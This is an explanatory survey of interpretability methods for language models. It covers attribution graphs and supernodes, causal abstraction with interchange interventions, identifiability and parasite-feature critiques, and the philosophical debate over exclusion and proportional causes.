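Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, although the graph leaves out much of the detail.

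Other graphs explain much less. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. In another test, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph showed that its answer, B, came from the correct option, but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that step depended on attention. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

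### Supernodes

Each name in the Dallas example, such as "Texas", stands for a group of features that researchers treat as one unit, a *supernode*. Ameisen and colleagues give another example, where a model completes the acronym for the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features are active on the word "Digital", which respond to it in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym, so the three can form one supernode.

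Grouping features into supernodes, like grouping entries in a hospital log, can combine things that behave differently. Suppose a supernode contains two features whose connections to "say Austin" have strengths of 2 and 0.5. A total activation of 4 adds 8 to the input of "say Austin" if it all comes from the first feature, but only 2 if it all comes from the second. The total is therefore not enough to predict what happens next, as with a grouping of states that isn't lumpable. The problem is worse if one feature promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, because their effects can cancel.

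Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand into supernodes. They looked for features that were active in similar contexts, had similar effects on the output or had similar edges, depending on which mattered for the mechanism they were describing. They wanted the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groups they needed.

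### Three ways to automate the grouping

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group components that have similar causes and similar effects. They use neurons instead of learned features because some of them had found earlier that circuits made of neurons can be about as sparse as circuits made of features. For each neuron, they calculate how much each prompt token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. These two sets of contributions make up the neuron's *attribution profile*.

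They then compare each pair of neurons on both lists and combine the two similarities with a *harmonic mean*, which is low if either similarity is low. Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for outputs score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. A standard clustering algorithm uses these scores to group the neurons, and a language model writes the labels. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

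Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a paper that first appeared in November 2025, group features by how they respond to a few extra prompts. (These *probe prompts* are unrelated to the classifiers called probes.) For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes sentences such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles:

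- It detects one particular word.
- It detects a concept that several words express.
- It responds diffusely to a relationship.
- It promotes a word that is about to appear.

Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. On the original prompt, one feature peaked on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On the probe prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as", whenever "capital" came next, so under the rules it was named "say capital".

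Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model, GPT-5 mini, for the whole task. The model first describes each feature, using the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses and five pieces of text that activate it. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, adds the rest in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups where needed. Its input doesn't include the graph's edges or each feature's layer.

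| Method | Basis for the groups | Compared with | Cost per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (Ameisen and colleagues) | A researcher's judgement | No other grouping | One to two hours of a researcher's time |
| Attribution profiles (Arora and colleagues) | Similar causes and effects | Standard clustering methods | No manual grouping, but a researcher sets the number of groups |
| Probe prompts (Birardi and Paulo) | Responses to four or five extra prompts | Random features, the most influential features, one graph grouped by hand | 14 to 24 minutes on one graphics processor, including making the graph |
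| Language model (Patel and colleagues) | Written descriptions of the features | Random groups, 15 graphs grouped by hand | About 5 cents for 40 to 80 features, 60 cents for about 585 |

### How well the automatic groups hold up

Birardi and Paulo tested their groups by trying to change a model's answer. To turn a question about Indiana into one about Minnesota, they suppressed the groups related to Indiana and amplified those related to Minnesota. They counted an attempt as successful if the model's reply contained the start of the new answer, Saint Paul. They compared the results with those from intervening on random features and on the features with the most influence in the graph.

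| What the model had to name | Success with labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 77.8% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The success rates for labelled groups are for the best of seven combinations of groups, with the intervention strength adjusted for each case. With all the groups at the default strength, only about 31% of the swaps between states succeeded. The random features had three attempts per case, also with adjusted strengths, so the labelled groups' extra attempts can't explain a gap as large as the one for states. The groups clearly capture something about how the model recalls capitals and authors, but much less about how it recalls painters.

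Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatic grouping with a human one on only one graph, the one for Dallas. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about each of the other 49 states. The automatic groups for Dallas succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38, while the human features with shuffled labels never succeeded. The human grouping amplified far fewer features, an average of four per attempt against about 97 for the automatic one. However, the attempts with human groups also relied on the automatic method, which supplied the groups to suppress for the other 49 states in every case.

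Patel and colleagues mostly measured whether the groups made sense to a language model. In one test, the model was given a group's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for human-made groups, 81% for automatic groups of similar size and 22% for random ones. But the automatic method forms its groups from the same kind of written descriptions that this test uses, which probably gives it an advantage. In another test, the model had to identify pieces of text that activated a group's features. The human-made and automatic groups both scored about 82%, compared with 55% for random groups.

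They also wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Their method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

Arora and colleagues checked whether their groups mixed neurons with opposite effects. With 64 groups, almost none of the neuron pairs grouped by their method had opposite effects on all the likely outputs, compared with 10% for *k*-means, a common grouping method. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly the groups were separated, their method scored 0.19 and *k*-means 0.02, so even their method's groups overlapped a great deal. A variant of their method scored 0.27, but 5% of its pairs had opposite effects. The best method therefore depends partly on whether a researcher cares more about separating the groups clearly or about keeping neurons with opposite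 effects apart.

In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off one group of neurons related to Dallas and Texas lowered the probability of "Austin" from 97% to 53% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22%. Most other groups had little effect on their own.

Researchers have tried all of these methods on state capitals, where they already know that the model should identify a state as an intermediate step. Arora and colleagues also examined a less well understood case, a prompt that led the model to give harmful advice about leftover pills in 28% of replies. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of 23 neurons that responded to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. The method had therefore found groups that affected the model's replies without a known mechanism to guide the search.

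In a broader search, Patel and colleagues grouped the features in 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and used a language model to select the ten most promising. Only two of the ten were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active while the model being studied completed a sentence about a highway that follows "the North", before the text had mentioned water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River".

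### The prompt, the grain and the describer

A supernode groups features for a particular use. The three "Digital" features belong together in a question about an acronym, but their differences might matter in a text about digital cameras. Birardi and Paulo point out that even a polysemantic feature can be useful in a group if only one of its meanings is relevant to the prompts under study. This may help explain why Arora and colleagues can work with ordinary neurons. However, a group found with one set of prompts may not work for another.

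The number of groups and the amount of detail also depend on researchers' choices. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym at four settings. They gave each version a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes came from features instead of errors or pruned nodes. The most detailed version had 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, the version with the usual settings had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and the smallest had 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. No setting is correct for every purpose, because smaller graphs are much easier to follow but less complete.

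Birardi and Paulo checked whether their four roles matched natural clusters in the data. The best number of clusters ranged from 8 to 13, depending on the statistical method. The roles were broadly consistent with these clusters but coarser, and the role for detecting single words seemed to combine two different kinds of feature.

Finally, a group's label depends on who or what writes it, and plausible labels are easy to produce. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who obtained plausible descriptions of features even in transformers with random weights.

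A feature's label can seem sensible and still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They had labelled one feature, based on examples of text, as detecting sums that end in 5. When they checked it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The two descriptions agree on 36 + 59 but not on 37 + 58, which also ends in 5. Patel and colleagues likewise found that their language model's labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known steps. Researchers can catch such mistakes for addition by trying every case, but they can't do that for a feature labelled "harmful request".

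## Testing by intervention whether a high-level account matches a network

As with the damaged transistors in the 6502, showing that a network needs a part doesn't show what the part does. If a model stops refusing harmful requests when a researcher switches off a group of features labelled "harmful request", the group has *causal relevance* to refusals. Its *causal role*, the job it does in producing them, could be to detect the harm, choose the words of the refusal or supply a constant that later layers happen to depend on.

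It can be hard to establish even whether a component is relevant to a behavior. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced Nif, a zebra finch brain region that sends signals to an area controlling song. This severely degraded the birds' learned songs, but after permanent damage to Nif, the songs recovered within days. The birds didn't need Nif to sing a song they already knew. Silencing it suddenly had disrupted the song area, which needed time to readjust.

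Experiments on language models can mislead researchers in the opposite way. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. When they disabled the name-mover heads, other heads took over copying the name, and the model did almost as well as before. Because of this *self-repair*, a small change in output after removing a part is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

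### Two routes to the same result

To test a claim about a part's role, researchers can write the proposed account as an algorithm with named variables. They then check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal abstraction* is the formal version of this idea. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, credit the general definition to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and base a stricter version on work by Beckers and Halpern (2019). The definition has three parts:

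- A *state map*, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Many activation vectors can translate into the same state, so the map is usually a coarse-graining.
- An *intervention map*, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The simplest kind of intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever would normally determine it.
- The two routes from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm must give the same result:

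τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is an intervention on the network, and Run gives the values of all the variables after the computation finishes. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm with it.

In the stricter version, *constructive abstraction*, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. The groups can't overlap, but some neurons may belong to none of them.

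### One interchange intervention

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, *s* = *a* + *b*. For the inputs 1, 2, 3, *s* is 3 and the total is 6. For 4, 5, 7, *s* is 9 and the total is 16.

In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the algorithm on one input, the *base*, but sets one variable to the value it has for another input, the *source*. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 7 as the source, *s* becomes 9 while *c* remains 3, so the algorithm outputs 12. The researcher then does the same in the network by copying the activity thought to carry *s* from the source run into the base run. The network passes if it also outputs 12.

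Say the network has two neurons. Neuron 1 computes *a* + *b* + 2*c* and neuron 2 computes 2*a* + 2*b* − *c*. The output is 0.6 times neuron 1 plus 0.2 times neuron 2, which always equals *a* + *b* + *c*.

| Copied from the source run | Activations in the base run | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (9, 3) | 6 |
| Neuron 1 | (23, 3) | 14.4 |
| Neuron 2 | (9, 11) | 7.6 |
| Both neurons | (23, 11) | 16 |
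| The combination that equals *s* | (15, 15) | 12 |

Copying either neuron fails because each one mixes *s* with *c*. But adding neuron 1 to twice neuron 2 and dividing by 5 gives *s*, which is 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run. Raising *s* from 3 to 9 without changing *c* adds 6 to neuron 1 and 12 to neuron 2, which makes the output 12.

The same neurons can't pass the test for a different algorithm, *a* + (*b* + *c*). Its intermediate variable is *b* + *c*, which is 12 for the source, so it predicts 1 + 12 = 13 for the base 1, 2, 3 and 2 + 12 = 14 for the base 2, 1, 3. Both bases give the activations (9, 3), so any change to the neurons has the same effect on both and can't produce two different totals. An intervention can rule out an algorithm for these neurons even if the algorithm gives the right total for every input.

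A single match could be luck, so researchers test many pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The score is hard to interpret without a baseline, since swaps at an irrelevant location can score 50% when there are only two possible outputs.

### Searching for the right directions

In the adding network, the combination that carries *s* was easy to work out. In a layer with thousands of neurons, researchers need an automatic search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced one, *distributed alignment search*, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024). It looks for a rotation of the activation space after which some of the new axes carry the variable:

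1. Rotate the activation vectors of the base and the source in the same way.
2. Copy the first few coordinates from the source to the base.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error.

The search changes only the rotation, using many pairs of inputs, and keeps the network and the algorithm fixed. The rotation is an *alignment map*, a function that specifies which directions in a network stand for which variables of an algorithm. For the adding network, the search should find axes along (1, 2), which carries *s*, and (2, −1), which carries *c*.

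Geiger and colleagues describe a neural network trained on a version of a task that psychologists sometimes give to children and animals. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find these two intermediate results in separate groups of neurons, but they could separate them after rotating the network's activation space.

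### Forty-five thousand readings of one small network

Passing an interchange test would settle how a network works only if no rival account also passed. An explanation is *identifiable* if only one candidate fits the evidence and meets the criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested for identifiability in networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Like the hand-made networks A and B, it computes XOR, which is whether its inputs differ.

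Researchers used two methods to search for explanations of how a network computes XOR. In the first, they listed every circuit in the network that computes XOR by itself, then every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. In the second, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for places in the network where the intermediate gates scored 100% on interchange interventions.

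| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves | 85 |
| Consistent readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Consistent readings in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect placements of the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect placements.

One source of the ambiguity is that a researcher has to decide which activations count as 0 ("off") and which as 1 ("on"). Neuron 1 in network A outputs 0, 1 or 2. It detects that at least one input is 1 if outputs of 1 and 2 both count as "on", or that both inputs are 1 if only 2 does. The second reading fails in network A because neuron 2 also detects that both inputs are 1, so no neuron would distinguish one active input from none. But if the output also depended on a third neuron that detected at least one active input, both readings of neuron 1 would be consistent.

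Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

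Many of these explanations conflict less than one might think from the totals. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a network may well hold the same information twice. The two algorithms are harder to reconcile because they describe different intermediate steps. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't help much either, since using one fewer neuron is a poor reason to prefer a completely different account.

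Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not mind having several explanations that work. It becomes a problem when a researcher finds one of them and reports it as *the* mechanism.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

With more freedom in the alignment map, the tests can become empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered maps that can be any reversible function, however complicated, instead of just a rotation. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

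- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for real networks. The adding network breaks the second condition because the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 give the same activations, which is why it could fail the test for *a* + (*b* + *c*).

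The theorem holds for roughly the same reason that a large enough lookup table can imitate any rule. Each input produces a distinct activation vector, so a complicated map can encode which two inputs were used in a swap. The swap usually produces a mixture that no single input would, so the map can convert that mixture into whichever activation vector leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The agreement then comes from the map, and the network contributes little more than the last step.

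Sutter and colleagues' experiments used sentences like the one about John and Mary. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned. Using small neural networks as alignment maps, they reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task and don't meet the theorem's last condition. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with two small trained models that had never learned the task.

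In a model with 410 million weights, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. The most complicated map scored nearly 100% throughout, including before training began. Rotations therefore seem to be the better choice, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

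The choice of map can also affect where a variable seems to be. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, but the difference disappeared with more complicated maps. A researcher who tested only rotations might conclude that the third layer no longer keeps the two comparisons in usable form.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can find it. For the same task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that stores the first object and computes the answer in one step. Even their complicated maps scored about 50% on it, which is chance.

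### Parasite features

Even linear maps can produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. The experiment adds a neuron that outputs −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

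We can now test an absurd rule, that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". We'll assume that one direction in the activation space controls the verb, giving "is" below 0 and "are" above it. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so both are at −0.5 along this direction. With the inert neuron's value listed first, "the man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (1, −0.5).

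An alignment map can treat the diagonal between the two directions as a single variable. The two subjects differ along this diagonal only because of the inert gender neuron. Copying the value from "the woman" into "the man" moves the activations along the diagonal by (1, 1), to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The opposite swap moves the activations for "the woman" to (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is". Both swaps produce the verb that the absurd rule predicts, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

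A *parasite feature* is a false variable of this kind. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can create one whenever both directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart compared with their spread. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then looked for parasites in real models without adding any neurons. Each map was a rotation followed by an unconstrained linear transformation of two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. This false match would soon be noticed, since the unaltered model writes "is" after "the woman".

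The second case is more worrying because the rule is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens column. If Llama 3.1 8B also has a variable for the carry, copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had found no such variable, but with the slightly more flexible maps, the swaps worked almost every time.

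Three further checks suggest that the maps had found a parasite:

- The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by 10. For a genuine variable, the number of the subject, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where the model writes "is" and "are".
- Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%.
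- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible way of adding treats a carried 1 as a 7.

The last check is the most convincing because it shows that the method would have appeared to confirm almost any step size. The removal test is weaker evidence because the rest of the model may have compensated for what was removed. Llama could still have a carry variable stored in a form that linear maps can't find.

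Researchers had already disagreed about similar cases. Makelov and colleagues described swaps that work by activating a normally dormant direction, and called them illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a swap can pass through directions with no normal effect on the output and still reveal a real variable. Sutter and colleagues instead attribute the fault to joining two directions that have no causal relation in the model. They concede that it is hard to define when two directions are unrelated, and give only conditions that should usually be sufficient.

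### Controls and new inputs

Allowing only simple maps rules out lookup tables, but it assumes that networks store variables in simple ways, and some don't. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that represent a symbol's position by the size of its vector and its identity by the vector's direction. A rotation can't separate the symbols at different positions, so a researcher who allows only rotations would miss these variables. But with no limit on the maps, the researcher would find variables that aren't there.

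Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights, a control borrowed from work on probes. Another control is to search for an absurd rule, such as a carry worth 7.

Tests on new inputs catch some false matches but not others. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their complicated maps on sentences with names absent from training, accuracy was low, as one would expect if the maps worked something like lookup tables. Parasite features can pass this test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make a review's topic control its sentiment, so that entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. They trained it on nouns such as "film" and "dinner" and tested it on others such as "concert" and "breakfast". Swapping the topic still made the intended label about 37 times as likely relative to the other one.

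### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted maps but don't think it defeats causal abstraction. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation makes the two match, because an experimenter could in principle use even an ugly translation to control the network. In this minimal sense, a network may implement a great many algorithms, most of which won't explain much.

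They illustrate the gap with a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. One part compares the first pair but affects nothing else, while another works out the final answer directly from all four objects. A suitable translation turns this circuit into the step-by-step algorithm. But to set the result of the first comparison, an experimenter has to rewire the part that computes the answer rather than just change a value. Many people would say the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm.

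Geiger and colleagues hold that an algorithm explains behaviour when it helps predict what the system will do in new situations. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing comparisons should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. They cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) that applied this standard to language models. Variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would cope with altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two numbers.

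They also set conditions for saying that part of a system *represents* a property. The part must carry information about the property that the system uses, which rules out the inert gender neuron, and it must be able to misrepresent the property.

This last condition makes it awkward to say that a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network compares pairs of faces correctly, except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. A more complicated algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, and by that account the network makes no mistake. We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer a simple algorithm that matches slightly less well.

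### Where a partial account holds

An accuracy of 78% could mean that an account is slightly wrong everywhere, or right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by treating inputs as points in a graph. They link two inputs if swapping between them gives the predicted result in both directions, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.

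One test used a small GPT-2 model trained to report whether a logical statement was true. The statement was true if conditions 1 and 2 both held, or if condition 3 did. Swapping activity between inputs at one location in the model suggested, with an accuracy of about 78%, that the location carried the final answer. But in the main group of inputs for which the swaps worked, conditions 1 and 2 almost never held together. The answer for such inputs depends only on condition 3, which suggests that the location carried condition 3 and not the answer.

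They repeated the procedure on "conditions 1 and 2 both hold" and found condition 1 at an earlier location. These results let them reconstruct the whole algorithm and reject a logically equivalent one, which checks whether condition 1 or 3 holds and whether condition 2 or 3 holds.

They also studied how a Gemma model keeps track of ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer". One hypothesis was that the model finds the answer to a question by the position of the relevant statement. Overall, only 24% of pairs of inputs were linked. The hypothesis worked well for questions about the first three statements or the last one, but poorly for the rest. A rule that kept only those four positions was 90% accurate.

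High accuracy within a group can be misleading, though. In a third test, Li and colleagues looked for the part of a Llama model's activations that carries the language spoken in a city. Overall accuracy was 14.3%, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between London and Sydney should leave the answer as "English", so a location that carried no information about language could still pass the test. Li and colleagues conclude that the location separates a few large languages but doesn't represent language in general.

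### How far to trust a score

Researchers usually report interchange accuracy as one number from a limited sample of swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats that number as an estimate of an average over inputs and interventions, both of which the researcher must specify. If an algorithm has many variables, swapping each with probability 0.1 tests a much weaker claim than swapping each with probability 0.5. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same account without either being wrong.

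Asiaee's simplest bound says how many swaps a given precision requires. To be 95% confident that a score is within ε of the true average, a researcher needs at least

*n* = ln(40) / (2ε²)

swaps, where 40 is 2 divided by the 5% chance of error. For a margin of two percentage points, that is about 4,600 swaps. The researcher must fix the number in advance, because someone who watches the results and stops at a good moment is likely to report too high a score.

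Asiaee also gives confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. Another method lets researchers concentrate on swaps they expect to fail, then reweights the results so that the estimate still describes the original mix of swaps. In experiments, a refined version of the intervals needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps than the simple one. Such statistics can't detect a parasite feature, which would get a narrow interval around a high score.

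### Comparing two networks without explaining either

Sometimes researchers only need to know whether two networks work the same way. If a small model and a large one do, studying the small one may be enough. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require stating the algorithm.

One way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm is to make variants of each by altering components that don't seem to matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. The next step is to measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If a network always resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other network, the score is 0. If its own variants are closer only half the time, the score is 1, because the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

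To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the scores also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

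Sun and Toneva then compared language models on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

The method still depends on earlier work to identify the components that don't matter, so mistakes in a published circuit carry over into the comparison. It also relies on overall similarity between activations. Lampinen and colleagues showed that such measures mostly reflect the easy properties a network computes, so two networks could score as equivalent while computing a harder property in different ways.

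## Which level an explanation should use

Lindsey and colleagues cited a group of "Texas" features to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". They could also have listed the individual features, or the activations of thousands of neurons. If all of these accounts are accurate, choosing between them requires a criterion other than accuracy. Philosophers have argued about the same choice for decades, mostly over whether to explain people's actions by their beliefs and pains or by their brain states.

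In a standard example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and no others. Someone shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. Did she peck because the target was red, or because it was scarlet?

### The exclusion argument

Some philosophers think that low-level causes leave no work for high-level ones. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, sets out the argument for mental causes. Suppose a headache makes someone want an aspirin:

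1. The desire supervenes on a brain state. Once that brain state occurs, the desire must occur too, whatever happened earlier.
2. The headache can therefore cause the desire only by causing the brain state beneath it.
3. But the headache also has a brain state beneath it, and that state is enough to cause the later one.
4. An event with one sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, except in cases of genuine overdetermination, such as two bullets that hit a victim's heart together.
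5. So either the headache or the first brain state isn't a cause. Kim assumes that a physical event with a cause always has a physical one, so the headache has to go.

Kim compares the headache and the desire to two successive shadows of a moving car. The second shadow reliably follows the first, but the first doesn't cause it.

The same reasoning seems to apply to Sophie. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, so its being red did nothing. Its exact mix of wavelengths was also enough, so its being scarlet did nothing either. Kim's argument is about the mind, and philosophers disagree about how far it extends.

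Kim's own solution is a kind of reduction. We first define pain by its role, as a state that results from tissue damage and causes wincing. If a certain kind of nerve activity plays this role in humans, then a person's pain is that activity and has all its effects, so there is no second cause to exclude. Kim allows a separate reduction for each species, or even each person, so multiple realisation is no obstacle. Kim thinks this kind of reduction probably works for beliefs and desires, but not for the way pain feels.

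Most high-level terms in interpretability describe roles or groups of parts. A "Texas" supernode is the same thing as its features, described differently, so the exclusion argument is no reason to deny that the supernode affects the answer. The argument also doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions.

### Proportional causes

In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* (2001), Yablo answers the exclusion argument by saying that a whole doesn't compete with its parts. Being red is part of being scarlet, in the sense that nothing can be scarlet without being red. Even if a target's being scarlet was enough to make Sophie respond, hardly anyone would conclude that its redness made no difference.

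Yablo holds that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with as much detail as the effect requires and no more. More precisely, a proportional cause must *screen off* any whole it belongs to and must not be screened off by any of its own parts. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second.

| Possible cause of the peck | What Sophie would do with other targets | Result |
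|---|---|---|
| The target was coloured | She ignores a green target, which is coloured but not red | Too broad |
| The target was red | She pecks at a crimson target, which is red but not scarlet | Proportional |
| The target was scarlet | She pecks at the crimson target, so redness alone is enough | Too narrow |

If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, she would ignore the crimson target, and "scarlet" would be the proportional cause. The right amount of detail therefore depends on how the system responds. Similarly, if someone in pain would still have winced had the underlying nerve activity been different, Yablo counts the pain as a better candidate for the cause of the wince than the nerve activity.

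However, mind and brain may not be related as red and scarlet are. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that different shades of a colour exclude each other, so a patch can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, but the physical bases of a mental state need not exclude each other. Nothing obvious stops a brain from being in two states at once that are each enough for pain.

Yablo also warns against a stricter rule, which would require a cause to screen off every rival and no rival to screen it off. This rule would usually leave us with no explanation. Yablo treats each comparison as a coin toss and calculates a 56% chance that neither of two candidates would pass, rising to 98% that none of five would. The figure for two should be 50%, because at most one candidate can pass, but the figure for five is still 98%.

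### Changing the cause

James Woodward's *interventionist* account counts one thing as a cause of another if some intervention on the first would change the second. By this standard, the target's being red and its being scarlet both cause Sophie to peck, because replacing the scarlet target with a green one would stop her.

Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree and distinguishes two ways a causal claim can go wrong. "She pecked because the target was coloured" is false, since it implies that she would peck at green. "She pecked because it was scarlet" is true, but it omits that other reds would also have made her peck.

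This avoids an objection from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y equals 6 whenever X is either 3 or 22. The claim "X = 3 caused Y = 6" mentions a value that wasn't necessary, because 22 would have had the same effect. If proportionality were a condition of truth, the claim would be false, which seems wrong. Woodward can call it true but incomplete.

Kim and Woodward also mean different things by "cause". Kim wants a cause to produce its effect, while Woodward asks only whether changing the cause would change the effect. The first of the car's shadows doesn't cause the second even in Woodward's sense, because shining a lamp on the first wouldn't stop the second from appearing. The target's redness does count as a cause in his sense. Kim could answer that nobody can change a target from red to green without also changing its exact shade, so the shade alone might still produce the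 effect. No experiment on Sophie could settle whether it does, so the exclusion argument is a poor guide to which explanation a scientist should give.

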